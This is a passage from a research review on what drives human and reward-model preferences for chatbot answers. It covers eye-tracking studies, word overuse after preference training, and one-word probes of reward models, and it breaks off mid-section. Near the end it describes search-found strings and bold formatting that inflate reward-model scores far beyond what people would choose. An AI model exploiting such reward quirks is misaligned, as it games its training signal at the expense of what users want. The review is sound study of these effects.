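He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to describe in words why a reward model scores one answer above another. An explanation passed their test if adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring answer raised that answer's score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered that one's. For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. The test measures faithfulness, since the reward model's own scores decide whether an explanation passes, and many explanations that sound reasonable evidently fail it.

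*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that AI judges can agree with people about which answer is better without giving the same reasons. When the judges' reasons were compared with people's, even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer about as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but its reasons matched people's much less well. This is only indirect evidence about what influences the score, because a judge's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

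## Eye movements and model attention

When people mark passages in an answer, they leave much of it without a clear verdict, but eye tracking also covers words nobody would think to highlight. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements as they judged chatbot answers, then compared the reading times with attention weights in 17 models.

### The reading experiment

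The answers came from OASST1, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers ranked several answers to each prompt. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues selected 360 English prompts and, for each, the two answers furthest apart in the ranking. They divided 24 participants into eight groups of three and gave each group 45 prompts. Each participant judged the answers to 30 and could skip up to 15 on unfamiliar topics. Participants read each prompt, rated the two answers one at a time, and then chose between them.

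The eye tracker took 60 measurements a second, and software matched each fixation (a pause of the eye) to the nearest word. For each word, this gave the total reading time, the length of the first fixation, and the number of fixations. The answers averaged 58 words, and readers never fixated on about half of the words. Readers can often take in a short or predictable word without looking straight at it, so a reading time of zero doesn't mean the word was unimportant.

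### Longer reading times in rejected answers

Readers spent more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, calculated here as the average difference between the two answers in a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Negative values mean longer or more frequent fixations in the rejected answer. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

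| Measure per word | Recorded, all pairs | Recorded, pairs read by all three people | Predicted from text, all pairs | Predicted from text, pairs read by all three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.09* |
| First fixation | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.19* |
| Number of fixations | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.06* | −0.01* |

These effects are small. If the differences are normally distributed, a d of −0.20 means the rejected answer had the longer reading time per word in about 58% of pairs. But the direction of the effects is enough to show that spending longer on an answer doesn't mean the reader prefers it.

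The labels "preferred" and "rejected" come from the OASST1 volunteers, not from the people whose eyes the researchers tracked. The participants' own choices matched the volunteers' in only 58% of trials, and in 42% for one group. So in many trials, the reader liked the "rejected" answer better.

This makes it unlikely that the readers' own preferences explain the difference in reading time. If they did, the 42% of trials in which readers made the opposite choice would cancel most of the effect, leaving 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 of it. A d of −0.20 would then require an effect of about −1.25 for the answers readers themselves preferred, which is implausibly large.

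The predicted reading times also suggest that the wording of the answers matters. A language model trained on earlier eye-tracking data predicts these times using only the text, not people's choices. The predictions still differ between chosen and rejected answers in the same direction as the measured times, though mostly by less. Rejected answers may simply contain more text that is hard to read, such as rare terms or clumsy phrasing.

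Word length can't explain why preferred answers had shorter reading times per word, because they contained longer words, which usually take more time to read. Answer length might explain some of the difference, since preferred answers had many more words and readers may skim long texts. Comparing only pairs of similar length would help to check this.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. The average was almost the same for preferred and rejected answers (3.06 and 3.05 microsiemens).

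### The comparison with attention

Of the 17 models, BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, in which each word can draw on the text before and after it. The others are decoders, in which each word can draw only on the text before it, as in most chatbots. The decoders include pretrained models, versions tuned to follow instructions and human preferences, and three reward models: UltraRM, Eurus-RM and QRM-Llama3.1.

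For each layer of a model, the researchers averaged the attention over all heads and calculated how much each token received from the rest of the answer. They then added up the attention to the tokens in each word and computed the Spearman correlation between attention and reading time. They did this separately for each answer and then averaged the correlations, so differences between answers can't create a false match, as they could if the answers were pooled.

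Total reading time and the number of fixations matched attention better than the length of the first fixation did. In encoders, the first layer matched readers best. In most decoders, the middle and upper layers matched best and the early layers matched poorly. Correlations were higher for answers that all three people in a group had read, probably because averaging their reading times removes some noise.

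The attention of pretrained Llama 3.1 generally matched readers' eye movements better than that of its instruction-tuned version or the reward model QRM-Llama3.1, so training on human preferences isn't necessary for human-like attention. Llama 3 and 3.1 had lower correlations with eye movements than the older Llama 2, and model size made little difference.

The result for QRM, however, is little evidence of how learning a reward affects attention. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report that its underlying network stayed fixed during reward training, so this training can't have changed the attention weights. Any difference from pretrained Llama 3.1 must come from something else, such as earlier training of the network.

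Attention in all three reward models matched readers' eye movements better when the models received the prompt along with the answer. The readers had also seen the prompt first, and a word can matter more when it answers the question. Researchers computing attributions for a reward model should therefore include the prompt in the input, even if they only want values for the answer.

Model attention didn't consistently match readers' eye movements better on preferred answers, although Lopez-Cardona and colleagues make that general claim in their abstract. Some BERT models matched readers better on rejected answers. The paper also contradicts itself about decoders and encoders. In the results, decoders match readers better overall, while encoders show a larger difference between preferred and rejected answers. The conclusions reverse both findings. Until someone resolves this, the comparison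 of model families is weak evidence for any link between attention and preference.

### Word length, position and the choice of layer

Reading time and attention can match because both depend on word length. The average correlation between a word's length and its total reading time was 0.43, or 0.49 for answers that all three people had read. Attention probably depends on word length too, because a word's attention is the sum of the attention on its tokens. If a model splits "unbelievable" into three tokens and every token receives the same attention, the word gets three times as much as "the", which is a single token.

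A partial correlation can remove the part of a match that word length explains. With $t$ for reading time, $a$ for attention and $\ell$ for word length, the formula is

$$\rho_{at\cdot \ell}=\frac{\rho_{at}-\rho_{a\ell}\,\rho_{t\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{a\ell}^2)(1-\rho_{t\ell}^2)}}$$

Suppose attention correlates with word length at 0.6 and with reading time at 0.30. These two values are invented, but the 0.43 correlation between reading time and word length is the measured average. Word length alone would then produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.26 between attention and reading time. Controlling for word length reduces the correlation from 0.30 to a partial correlation of only 0.06. Word frequency also affects reading time, so a full analysis would control for both.

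Word position can also create a false match between attention and eye movements. In a decoder, each word can attend only to itself and earlier words, so early words can receive attention from more positions. If every word in a ten-word answer spreads its attention evenly over the words it can attend to, the first word receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 and the last receives 0.1. If readers also look longer at early words, the rankings by attention and by viewing time will agree, even though the model in this example treats all words alike. Dividing each word's total by the number of positions that can attend to it would reduce this effect.

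Comparing preferred answers with rejected ones adds to the problem because preferred answers are longer. In a longer answer, attention and reading time can both decline over more tokens, so the correlation between them could be higher even if position is their only link.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also picked the layer with the highest correlation for each model, which probably inflates the results only slightly. If a model had 32 equally good layers, and their correlations varied between answers by about 0.2, as correlations with word length do, picking the best layer would add less than 0.03 over the 214 answers that all three people read. Even that could matter when two versions of the same model have similar results.

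A larger problem is that the layer whose attention best matches eye movements may have little effect on the model's output, as with the attention heads chosen for their match with translation errors. The researchers didn't remove or replace words to see how a reward model's score changed. The experiment therefore compares human reading with attention, but doesn't test whether the words that get more attention have more influence on the score.

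### Mouse movements and gaze outside the laboratory

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) studied whether behaviour can predict which answer a person prefers. Its dataset, IFLLM, comes from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions about each. In the main part of the study, they saw two chatbots' answers side by side and chose one. A webcam program estimated where they were looking, and the website recorded gaze and mouse position about ten times a second.

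Chang and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict readers' choices in 695 pairs of answers. Its inputs included the lengths of the question and the answers, the time the reader spent on each answer, and how far the reader got. The table compares this model with models that had only the text.

| Information available to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without training | 53.0% |
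| Text only, small ModernBERT model trained on the choices | 55.5% |
| All behavioural and length features | 60.7% |
| Selected features, without mouse data | 60.9% |
| Selected features, without gaze data | 62.7% |
| Selected features, with both | 64.2% |

The reported gain from about 55% to 64% is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs on which they later tested the model. The version with all the features avoids this problem and reached 60.7%. Some of the difference between the two versions may still come from dropping unhelpful features.

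Removing mouse data lowered accuracy more than removing gaze data. One reason is that long answers didn't fit in their boxes, so readers had to move the mouse there to scroll. The mouse then followed the gaze closely and showed how far someone had read. Short answers didn't require scrolling. For these, mouse and gaze were only weakly related, and the random forest relied more on gaze. Gaze was also estimated by webcam, which is noisier than a laboratory eye tracker.

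On average, readers gave more attention to the early part of an answer, especially a long one. They finished short answers quickly and then reread them. Readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but looked nearer the middle of the first few lines in the left-hand one. A word's reading time can therefore depend on which side of the screen the answer appears.

People also tended to spend more time on the answers they liked and to read further into them. This finding and the longer reading times for rejected answers in OASST-ETC can both be true, because Chang and colleagues counted time on the whole answer, while Lopez-Cardona and colleagues averaged time per word. For example, someone might read all 100 words of a good answer at 0.2 seconds each, then give up on a bad one after 30 words at 0.4 seconds each. They would spend 20 seconds on the good answer and 12 on the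 bad one, despite taking twice as long per word on the bad one.

The predicted choices were also useful for training. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models with a variant of DPO and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results out of 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points. Predictions from the selected features without gaze raised it by 0.35, while adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19. The workers' own choices raised it by 0.11, but the comparison isn't quite fair because those choices lacked the confidence values used to train the other versions. All the training labels applied to whole answers, so the gains don't show which words the workers liked.

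### Reading behaviour in reward models

In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 38 students as they read pairs of short texts written by language models. Texts with higher quality scores had longer gaze time per pixel but shorter total fixation time, so the direction of the link between reading time and quality depended on the measure. Readers also went back to earlier words more often in the higher-scoring texts. He and colleagues suggest that rereading, usually a sign of difficulty, can also be a sign of deeper engagement.

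Together, the three measures explained about 10% of the variation in quality scores. This evidence is limited because the 487 pairs of readings covered only 39 texts. The statistical models accounted for differences between readers and between the systems that wrote the texts, but not between individual texts, so a few unusual texts could have a large effect on the results.

He and colleagues also added gaze measures to a small reward model. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.9% on the roughly 30% of the data where readers had a strong preference, and the gain was smaller where preferences were weak. The model's gaze input consisted of summary values for each text, such as total fixation time, and didn't include how long readers looked at each word.

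Earlier, in *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) had given Llama and Mistral reward models predicted reading times for individual tokens along with the words. They used existing models to predict these times from the text because recording readers for thousands of answers would have been expensive. For the pretrained Llama 3 model, the best version of the method raised accuracy on OASST1 from 65.5% to 71.5%. On HelpSteer2, another set of human preferences, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 62.4%.

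The predicted reading times depend only on the text, which the reward model already receives, so no one's eye movements on these answers contributed to the gain. The predictions may still make useful properties of words, such as rarity or difficulty, easier to learn from a few thousand examples. The extra inputs and trainable parameters might also help by themselves. Giving the reward model the same values in scrambled order would show how much of the gain depends on matching them to the right words.

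The test sets are also small, with 416 pairs from OASST1 and 364 from HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%, but it started below the 50% expected by chance, so much of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. Even if reading times help a reward model predict choices, the higher accuracy doesn't show that the words people read longest most influence its score.

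### Why predicting the winner doesn't identify the words

Suppose someone whose oven is broken asks for a vegan cheesecake recipe. One answer begins "No oven needed", which the reader takes in at a glance. They read to the end, pausing at "agar-agar", an ingredient they don't know. The other answer begins with instructions to heat the oven, so they stop reading. They choose the first answer, as the time they spent on each would predict, but the word they looked at longest had little to do with that choice. They would probably choose the same answer if "cornflour" replaced "agar-agar", but might not if that recipe needed an oven too.

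The same problem appears in the arithmetic. If $t_i$ is the time spent on word $i$, the total time for an answer is

$$T=\sum_i t_i$$

A model that predicts the choice from the total viewing time on each answer would give the same result if you randomly shuffled the times among the words within each answer, so its accuracy doesn't depend on which words people looked at. Some of Chang and colleagues' features do record where in the answer a person was looking during each part of the session, but their feature selection kept mainly the ones from the beginning and end.

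Reading behaviour can also result from a preference instead of causing it. Someone who decides after one sentence that an answer is good may read the rest because they have already chosen it. The time they spend on the later words then helps predict the choice, even though those words did not influence it. Recording when people decide might distinguish reading that shaped the choice from reading that followed it, but people don't always know when they decided.

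A direct test would record how long people spend reading each word while choosing between answers, then change some of the words and ask new readers to choose. The researcher could make the same changes in a reward model's input and compare the shift in its score with the shift in people's choices. Reading times would be useful if they predicted both shifts after controlling for word length, frequency and position. The edits would also show whether a change makes an answer more or less popular, which reading time alone does not show.

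IFLLM may already contain data for a simpler check. In a questionnaire after each conversation, Chang and colleagues asked the worker to copy out a sentence, to test whether people look longer at sentences they consider significant. They have not yet analysed the responses.

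## Words that become more common after preference training

Training can make some words far more common in a model's text. If this happens because people like those words, people should prefer texts that contain more of them. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested this prediction for scientific English, where readers had noticed that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate".

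### Counting words before and after training

Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. The Base version has only learned to predict text, while the Instruct version has also been through instruction tuning (training on example answers) and DPO. They had both versions continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common. After GPT-4o removed stray comments and repetition, about 2.3 million words remained from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

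They then counted dictionary forms by part of speech, so "delve" and "delves" count as one word. This measures word frequency in finished text, not the probability of each token. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had in the second halves of the same abstracts. The table shows some of the largest increases, with frequencies per million words.

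| Word | Base | Instruct | Increase | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 8.34 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 4.79 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% | 3.12 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 2.83 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% | 2.59 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% | 1.60 |

The words are still rare after these increases. Instruct used the adjective "nuanced" about once in 19,000 words. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct kept mentioning it while Base didn't. So some of the increases may just mean that Instruct stays closer to the topic.

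### The word score

To choose texts for their experiment, Juzek and Ward gave each word a score based on its increase:

$$s(w)=\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{f_I(w)-f_B(w)}{f_B(w)}\times 100\right)$$

Here $f_B$ and $f_I$ are the word's frequencies per million in the Base and Instruct texts. For "secondly", the increase is (103.4 − 6.1)/6.1, or about 1,595%, which gives a score of 1.60. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, and a word that appears twice counts twice.

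The score is unstable for rare words because it divides by the frequency in Base. "Nuanced" appeared only once or twice in Base's 2.3 million words, or 0.6 times per million. Its score would have dropped from 8.3 to about 4.1 if Base had used it twice as often, and would have been undefined if Base had never used it.

A later measure reduces this problem. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini continued 100,000 news sentences in each language, and Juzek compared the results with the original endings. With $c_M$ for the number of model continuations that contain a word and $c_H$ for the number of human ones, the measure is

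$$\mathrm{LPR}(w)=\log\frac{c_M(w)+\frac12}{c_H(w)+\frac12}$$

"Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's English continuations and in none of the human endings. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 421.5/0.5, whose logarithm is 6.74. Juzek also set this value to zero for any word that appeared in fewer than 20 of the model's continuations. The measure compares a chatbot with people, so it shows which words the chatbot overuses but not which stage of training caused the overuse.

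### The choice experiment

Juzek and Ward used GPT-4o to reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, then had Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept those with 90 to 110 words and removed any that contained one of 21 notorious chatbot words, such as "delve" and "underscore", because readers might recognise them. From the remaining 8,710, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts for each set of keywords and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score. The two versions averaged 105 and 104 words, but their average scores were 7.2 and 1.7.

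The study recruited its 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. About 90% were in Africa. Each participant saw 20 of the 30 pairs, with the versions randomly placed on the left or right, and chose the abstract they preferred overall in each pair. They also saw five pairs designed to introduce the task or check their attention and language skills.

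Juzek and Ward excluded 187 people, almost half of the participants. Of these, 158 failed the attention checks, 11 completed too few pairs, and 18 repeatedly answered faster than they could have read the texts. The final data contained 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

### A small and uneven preference

Participants chose the version with more promoted words 52.4% of the time (p < 0.01, chi-square test against 50%). But the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. If one version in a pair is better written, most of the about 135 ratings for that pair may favour it for reasons unrelated to its vocabulary.

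Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between pairs and between participants. It gave the same average of 52.4%, with a z-value of 33.20 and a p-value below 0.001. That z-value must come from a test against 0%, not 50%, because 4,038 ratings are far too few to measure a gap of 2.4 points so precisely. Dividing 52.4 by 33.20 gives a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%. This interval includes 50%, so the mixed model is compatible with no average preference.

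Preferences also differed between pairs. Juzek and Ward call the estimated variance of 0.006 low, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. If preferences follow a normal distribution, people would favour the version with fewer promoted words in nearly four out of ten such pairs. More participants would narrow the interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 30 pairs.

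When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", participants chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. These averages imply that about eight pairs contained the word. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average difference of 5.5 between the two versions, so these pairs had some of the largest differences in score. If people liked words in proportion to how much their use increased, they should have preferred the high-scoring version most strongly in these pairs, but they slightly preferred the low-scoring one. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after collecting the data. They suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, and say that more data is needed.

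The experiment is therefore evidence for at most a small average preference for abstracts with many of these words. It doesn't show that people like each word, since participants judged whole abstracts and no pair differed by only one word.

### From a small preference to a large increase

Juzek and Ward's hypothesis is that a preference too slight to notice in one comparison can add up during training. The formulas for preference training allow a rough check. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% chance of winning corresponds to a difference in reward of log(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. At the best solution to the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of the preferred text relative to the other by

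$$\exp\left(\frac{0.096}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, this factor is about 2.6. "Nuanced" became 84 times as common, which would require a $\beta$ of about 0.02. Repeated training could also produce an increase this large, since five rounds that each start from the previous round's model would multiply the odds by about 120.

This calculation is generous because it attributes the whole preference to a single word and assumes that training reaches its best solution. It shows that a small preference could produce a large increase under some settings, but not that this happened in Llama. Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on their participants' choices or have access to the comparisons that Meta used. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on ordinary comparisons and another on comparisons in which the promoted words are equally common in chosen and rejected answers. Researchers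 could then count how often those words appear in each model's output.

### Other differences between Base and Instruct

The increase from Base to Instruct can't be attributed to preference training alone, because Instruct also went through instruction tuning, safety training and training to use tools. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse, so learning from human feedback is the most plausible explanation. But Lin and colleagues had found a similar shift towards stylistic words in models trained only on example answers.

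*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that preferences don't explain everything. It stud
ied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which Chinese readers often complain about in chatbot writing. Across several training stages of open models, both instruction tuning and preference training tended to make the construction more common. It may behave differently from English words such as "nuanced", but the result shows that a writing habit can grow before a model is trained on any preference data.

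*Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) proposes a score designed to isolate the effect of preference learning without hand-picked word lists. The score compares human text, base models and instruct models across six model families. Including human text helps identify words that move away from ordinary usage, but comparing only these three sources can't separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning. That requires a model saved after instruction tuning and before preference training, which some open projects now publish.

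### The earlier experiment with "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, ran an earlier, smaller experiment with a different result. They first identified 21 words that GPT-3.5 overused and that had become more common in medical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. "Delves", for example, went from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. They later excluded these 21 words from the Llama experiment.

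GPT-3.5 wrote two new versions of each abstract from a summary. For one version, the prompt asked for four of the 21 words, and a script repeated the request until at least three appeared. For the other, the prompt banned all 21 words and 21 similar ones. Juzek and Ward selected 30 pairs, 15 of which had a form of "delve" in the first sentence. They recruited 201 participants in India and gave each of them five of these pairs, mixed with ten pairs in which neither version contained the words.

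After exclusions, 607 ratings of the 30 pairs remained. Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.174). When a version opened with "delve", about 58% chose the other one (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, about 52% chose the version with the words, which was not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.651).

The unclear result for the remaining pairs doesn't contradict the later experiment, because this study was too small to detect a preference of 52.4%. With about 300 ratings per group, chance typically shifts a percentage by about three points. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants associated "delve" with chatbots and had become wary of it. If so, a word can lose its appeal as people learn to associate it with chatbots, and choices collected before and after this happens would train a model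 differently.

### Differences in content between the versions

Neither experiment held content constant. In one pair about spinal injuries from the earlier study, the version with the words claims that the findings "surpass previous knowledge". The other version instead explains that managing blood pressure helps to limit damage from shock, and a reader may prefer it for that more useful conclusion. It isn't free of chatbot vocabulary either, since it contains "crucial", which is on the later study's list of overused words.

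Juzek and Ward recognised part of this problem. Requiring GPT-3.5 to include "surpasses" makes an abstract worse if the abstract doesn't report that one thing outperformed another. Their later design avoids forced words by letting Llama write freely and selecting versions afterwards. But the selection can introduce other differences, because the two texts in each pair were written separately and chosen for their extreme scores from an average of 174 candidates.

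For example, an abstract that numbers its findings with "firstly" and "secondly" gains 6.4 points, more than the average difference between the versions. Readers might prefer it because it is better organised. "Generalizability" usually comes with extra content, a remark about how widely the results apply. Juzek and Ward inspected the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind, but they acknowledge that other features of style may have influenced the choices. Matching the abstracts for length doesn't rule out differences in content, since two 105-word abstracts can still make different claims.

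A more controlled test would change one word in a finished abstract, for instance "underscore" to "show", and ask people which version they prefer. The effect of a single word would probably be smaller than 2.4 points, so the test would need many more ratings. It would also need many abstracts, because a word that suits one sentence may sound wrong in another.

### Whether raters and users want the same words

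Juzek and Ward suggest that the promoted words may appeal to the people who rate answers but annoy many chatbot users. Raters tend to be young and often live in the Global South, whereas most criticism of words like "delve" has come from the Global North. But neither experiment included participants from the Global North, so the experiments couldn't test whether the two groups differ. Participants in India disliked openings with "delve", so the dislike isn't limited to critics in the Global North.

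One popular explanation is that "delve" is more common in the English of the countries where raters live, such as Nigeria. In the earlier study, Juzek and Ward found no regional variety of English in which the 21 words were especially frequent. But the test was weak because most of the regional collections held only about a million words. "Delve" appeared less than once per million words even in the medical abstracts of 2020, so a collection of that size could easily miss a regional difference.

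The rating task may matter more than where raters live. Someone who has to compare unfamiliar texts quickly may treat sophisticated words as a sign of quality. The experiments may have understated this effect, since participants earned about $15 an hour and those who answered too fast were excluded.

Chatbots also differ in which words they overuse. In Juzek's study of news text, the ranking of overused English words for GPT-4.1-mini had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the ranking for Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with the ranking for Gemini. A preference shared by all raters would therefore explain only part of each model's vocabulary. Juzek also found that the 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1% more common in news articles on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. Journalists may have adopted the words, or chatbots may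 have written some of the text, so the increase isn't evidence that readers like the words.

Some researchers treat such vocabulary as a fault. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) lists buzzwords, needless jargon and the overuse of rare words among the features that lower text quality. Peng and colleagues found that five commercial chatbots used the Mandarin construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. Of 307 chatbot uses, only four were defective, but 52.8% were correct and unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of 33 human uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned these labels and the researchers audited them, so they don't directly measure what readers dislike.

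Raters and users may disagree even if they have the same taste, because overuse only becomes visible across many answers. A rater who sees "nuanced" once in a pair of abstracts may find it precise, while a user who sees it in every other answer may grow tired of it. Comparing two answers to a single prompt can't measure this fatigue.

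## What reward models respond to

Juzek and Ward counted words in a chatbot's output, but those counts can't show how a reward model scores the words. Researchers can test that directly, because a reward model returns a score for any text, however short or odd.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed widely, even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Google's Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and ranked "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" near the top. ("Sonder" is a recent coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.) The other, built on Meta's Llama, scored "freedom" highest and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

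The lowest-scoring tokens also differed: they were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse" in the Llama-based model. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers had more effect on the Gemma-based model, and training for helpful answers had more effect on the Llama-based one.

Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference to the scores. With "worst", negative words scored higher, as expected, but many tokens scored badly on both the positive and negative questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A high score can therefore mean that a word is a safe reply to almost any question, whatever people think of the thing it names.

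The effect of word frequency also depended on the question. More common words got significantly higher scores from all ten models for "best", from eight for "greatest" and from seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of this. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence that reward models overvalue common words is therefore fairly strong for "worst" and weak for "best". Any real effect is unlikely to reflect what people prefer, since Saini and colleagues found that the most frequent tokens in an answer account for little of the human preference.

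### Comparison with human rankings

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things with Wikipedia pages and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 people made 1.8 million such choices among more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored each item as an answer to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Many items are phrases, such as "Freedom of the press", so this comparison isn't limited to single tokens.

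Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between a reward model and the human ranking averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. If there are few ties, a tau of 0.29 means that the model and the people agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Pairs of reward models had an average tau of 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of item pairs, so the models share something that the human ranking lacks.

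| Item | Human rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Some of these gaps may exist because the two questions differ. A visitor who ranks "Gravity" above "Hope" may mean that it is more important, while "the greatest thing ever" suggests an answer about what is good or loved. Visitors also saw pictures and aren't a representative sample. The site provides no data on individual users, so we can't compare 0.29 with how well two groups of people would agree with each other.

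The low rank of "Black people" is harder to explain this way. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers, so reward models learn to give the names themselves low scores. If so, the low scores come from raters' objections to what those answers said about the groups.

### Scores inherited from the base model

The two models from the same developer learned from the same preference data, so people's choices can't explain why one ranked "love" first and the other "freedom". Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced the difference to the language models these two were built from.

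One test used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" or "freedom") and "communion" (relationships with others, as in "love" or "friends"). Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Negative questions reversed the pattern. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those in the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

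The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words, even in versions that had only learned to predict text. To find the tokens on which the two families differ most, Christian and colleagues treated the change from one language model to the other as if a reward had caused it. With $p$ for a token's probability under Gemma and $q$ for its probability under Llama, they calculated

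$$\mathrm{MWLR}=\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The second bracket alone would give absurdly large values for tokens that neither model would ever produce. If Gemma gives a stray code fragment a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-8}$, the difference in logs is 9.2. Multiplying by the average probability reduces this to almost nothing. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest value among roughly 85,000 tokens, and a formatting marker had the lowest, with "Love" just above it. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

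Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on both families, using identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and persisted across different sources and amounts of preference data. Part of what a reward model favours therefore comes from the text its base model learned from, rather than from the people whose choices trained it. Even if influential tokens match people's preferences in a Llama-based reward model, they may not in a Gemma-based one.

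### The same token in a long answer

A one-word answer may say little about the influence of that word in an ordinary reply. The Shapley formula makes the gap precise. For an answer of $N$ tokens, it can be written as

$$\phi_i=\frac1N\big[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\text{terms for adding token } i \text{ to other tokens}$$

The one-word experiment measures only $v(\{i\})$, the score of the token by itself. In a 300-token answer, that case has a weight of 1/300. The experiment doesn't measure the cases where the token joins other text, which make up the other 299/300.

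The surrounding text can completely change a token's effect. "The" is a useless answer to the question about the greatest thing, but most English answers need it, and ".assertFalse" makes sense in a software test. "Freedom" might raise the score of a reply about civil rights and lower that of a cake recipe. A single token, like a text with gaps, is also unfamiliar input for a reward model.

Christian and colleagues' search for longer answers shows that a few extra tokens can change a score substantially. The Gemma-based model that ranked "LOVE" first gave the bare word a score of 4.56, but 9.05 with the Markdown codes for bold type around it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 4.49-point difference means people would choose the bold version about 99% of the time, which is hard to believe when the word is the same.

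The same kind of search on the question "What is the best thing ever?" found a string that scores 9.68 and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Few people would want that as an answer. Because the search looked for extreme scores, these strings are weak evidence of how the model ranks ordinary replies, but they show that some combinations of tokens can score very highly without resembling anything people chose.

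### Removing the question and changing its numbers

Scoring longer texts with parts missing or changed is closer to how reward models work in practice. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Their reward models had learned to predict whether a solution is correct, so the results are more about correctness than taste.

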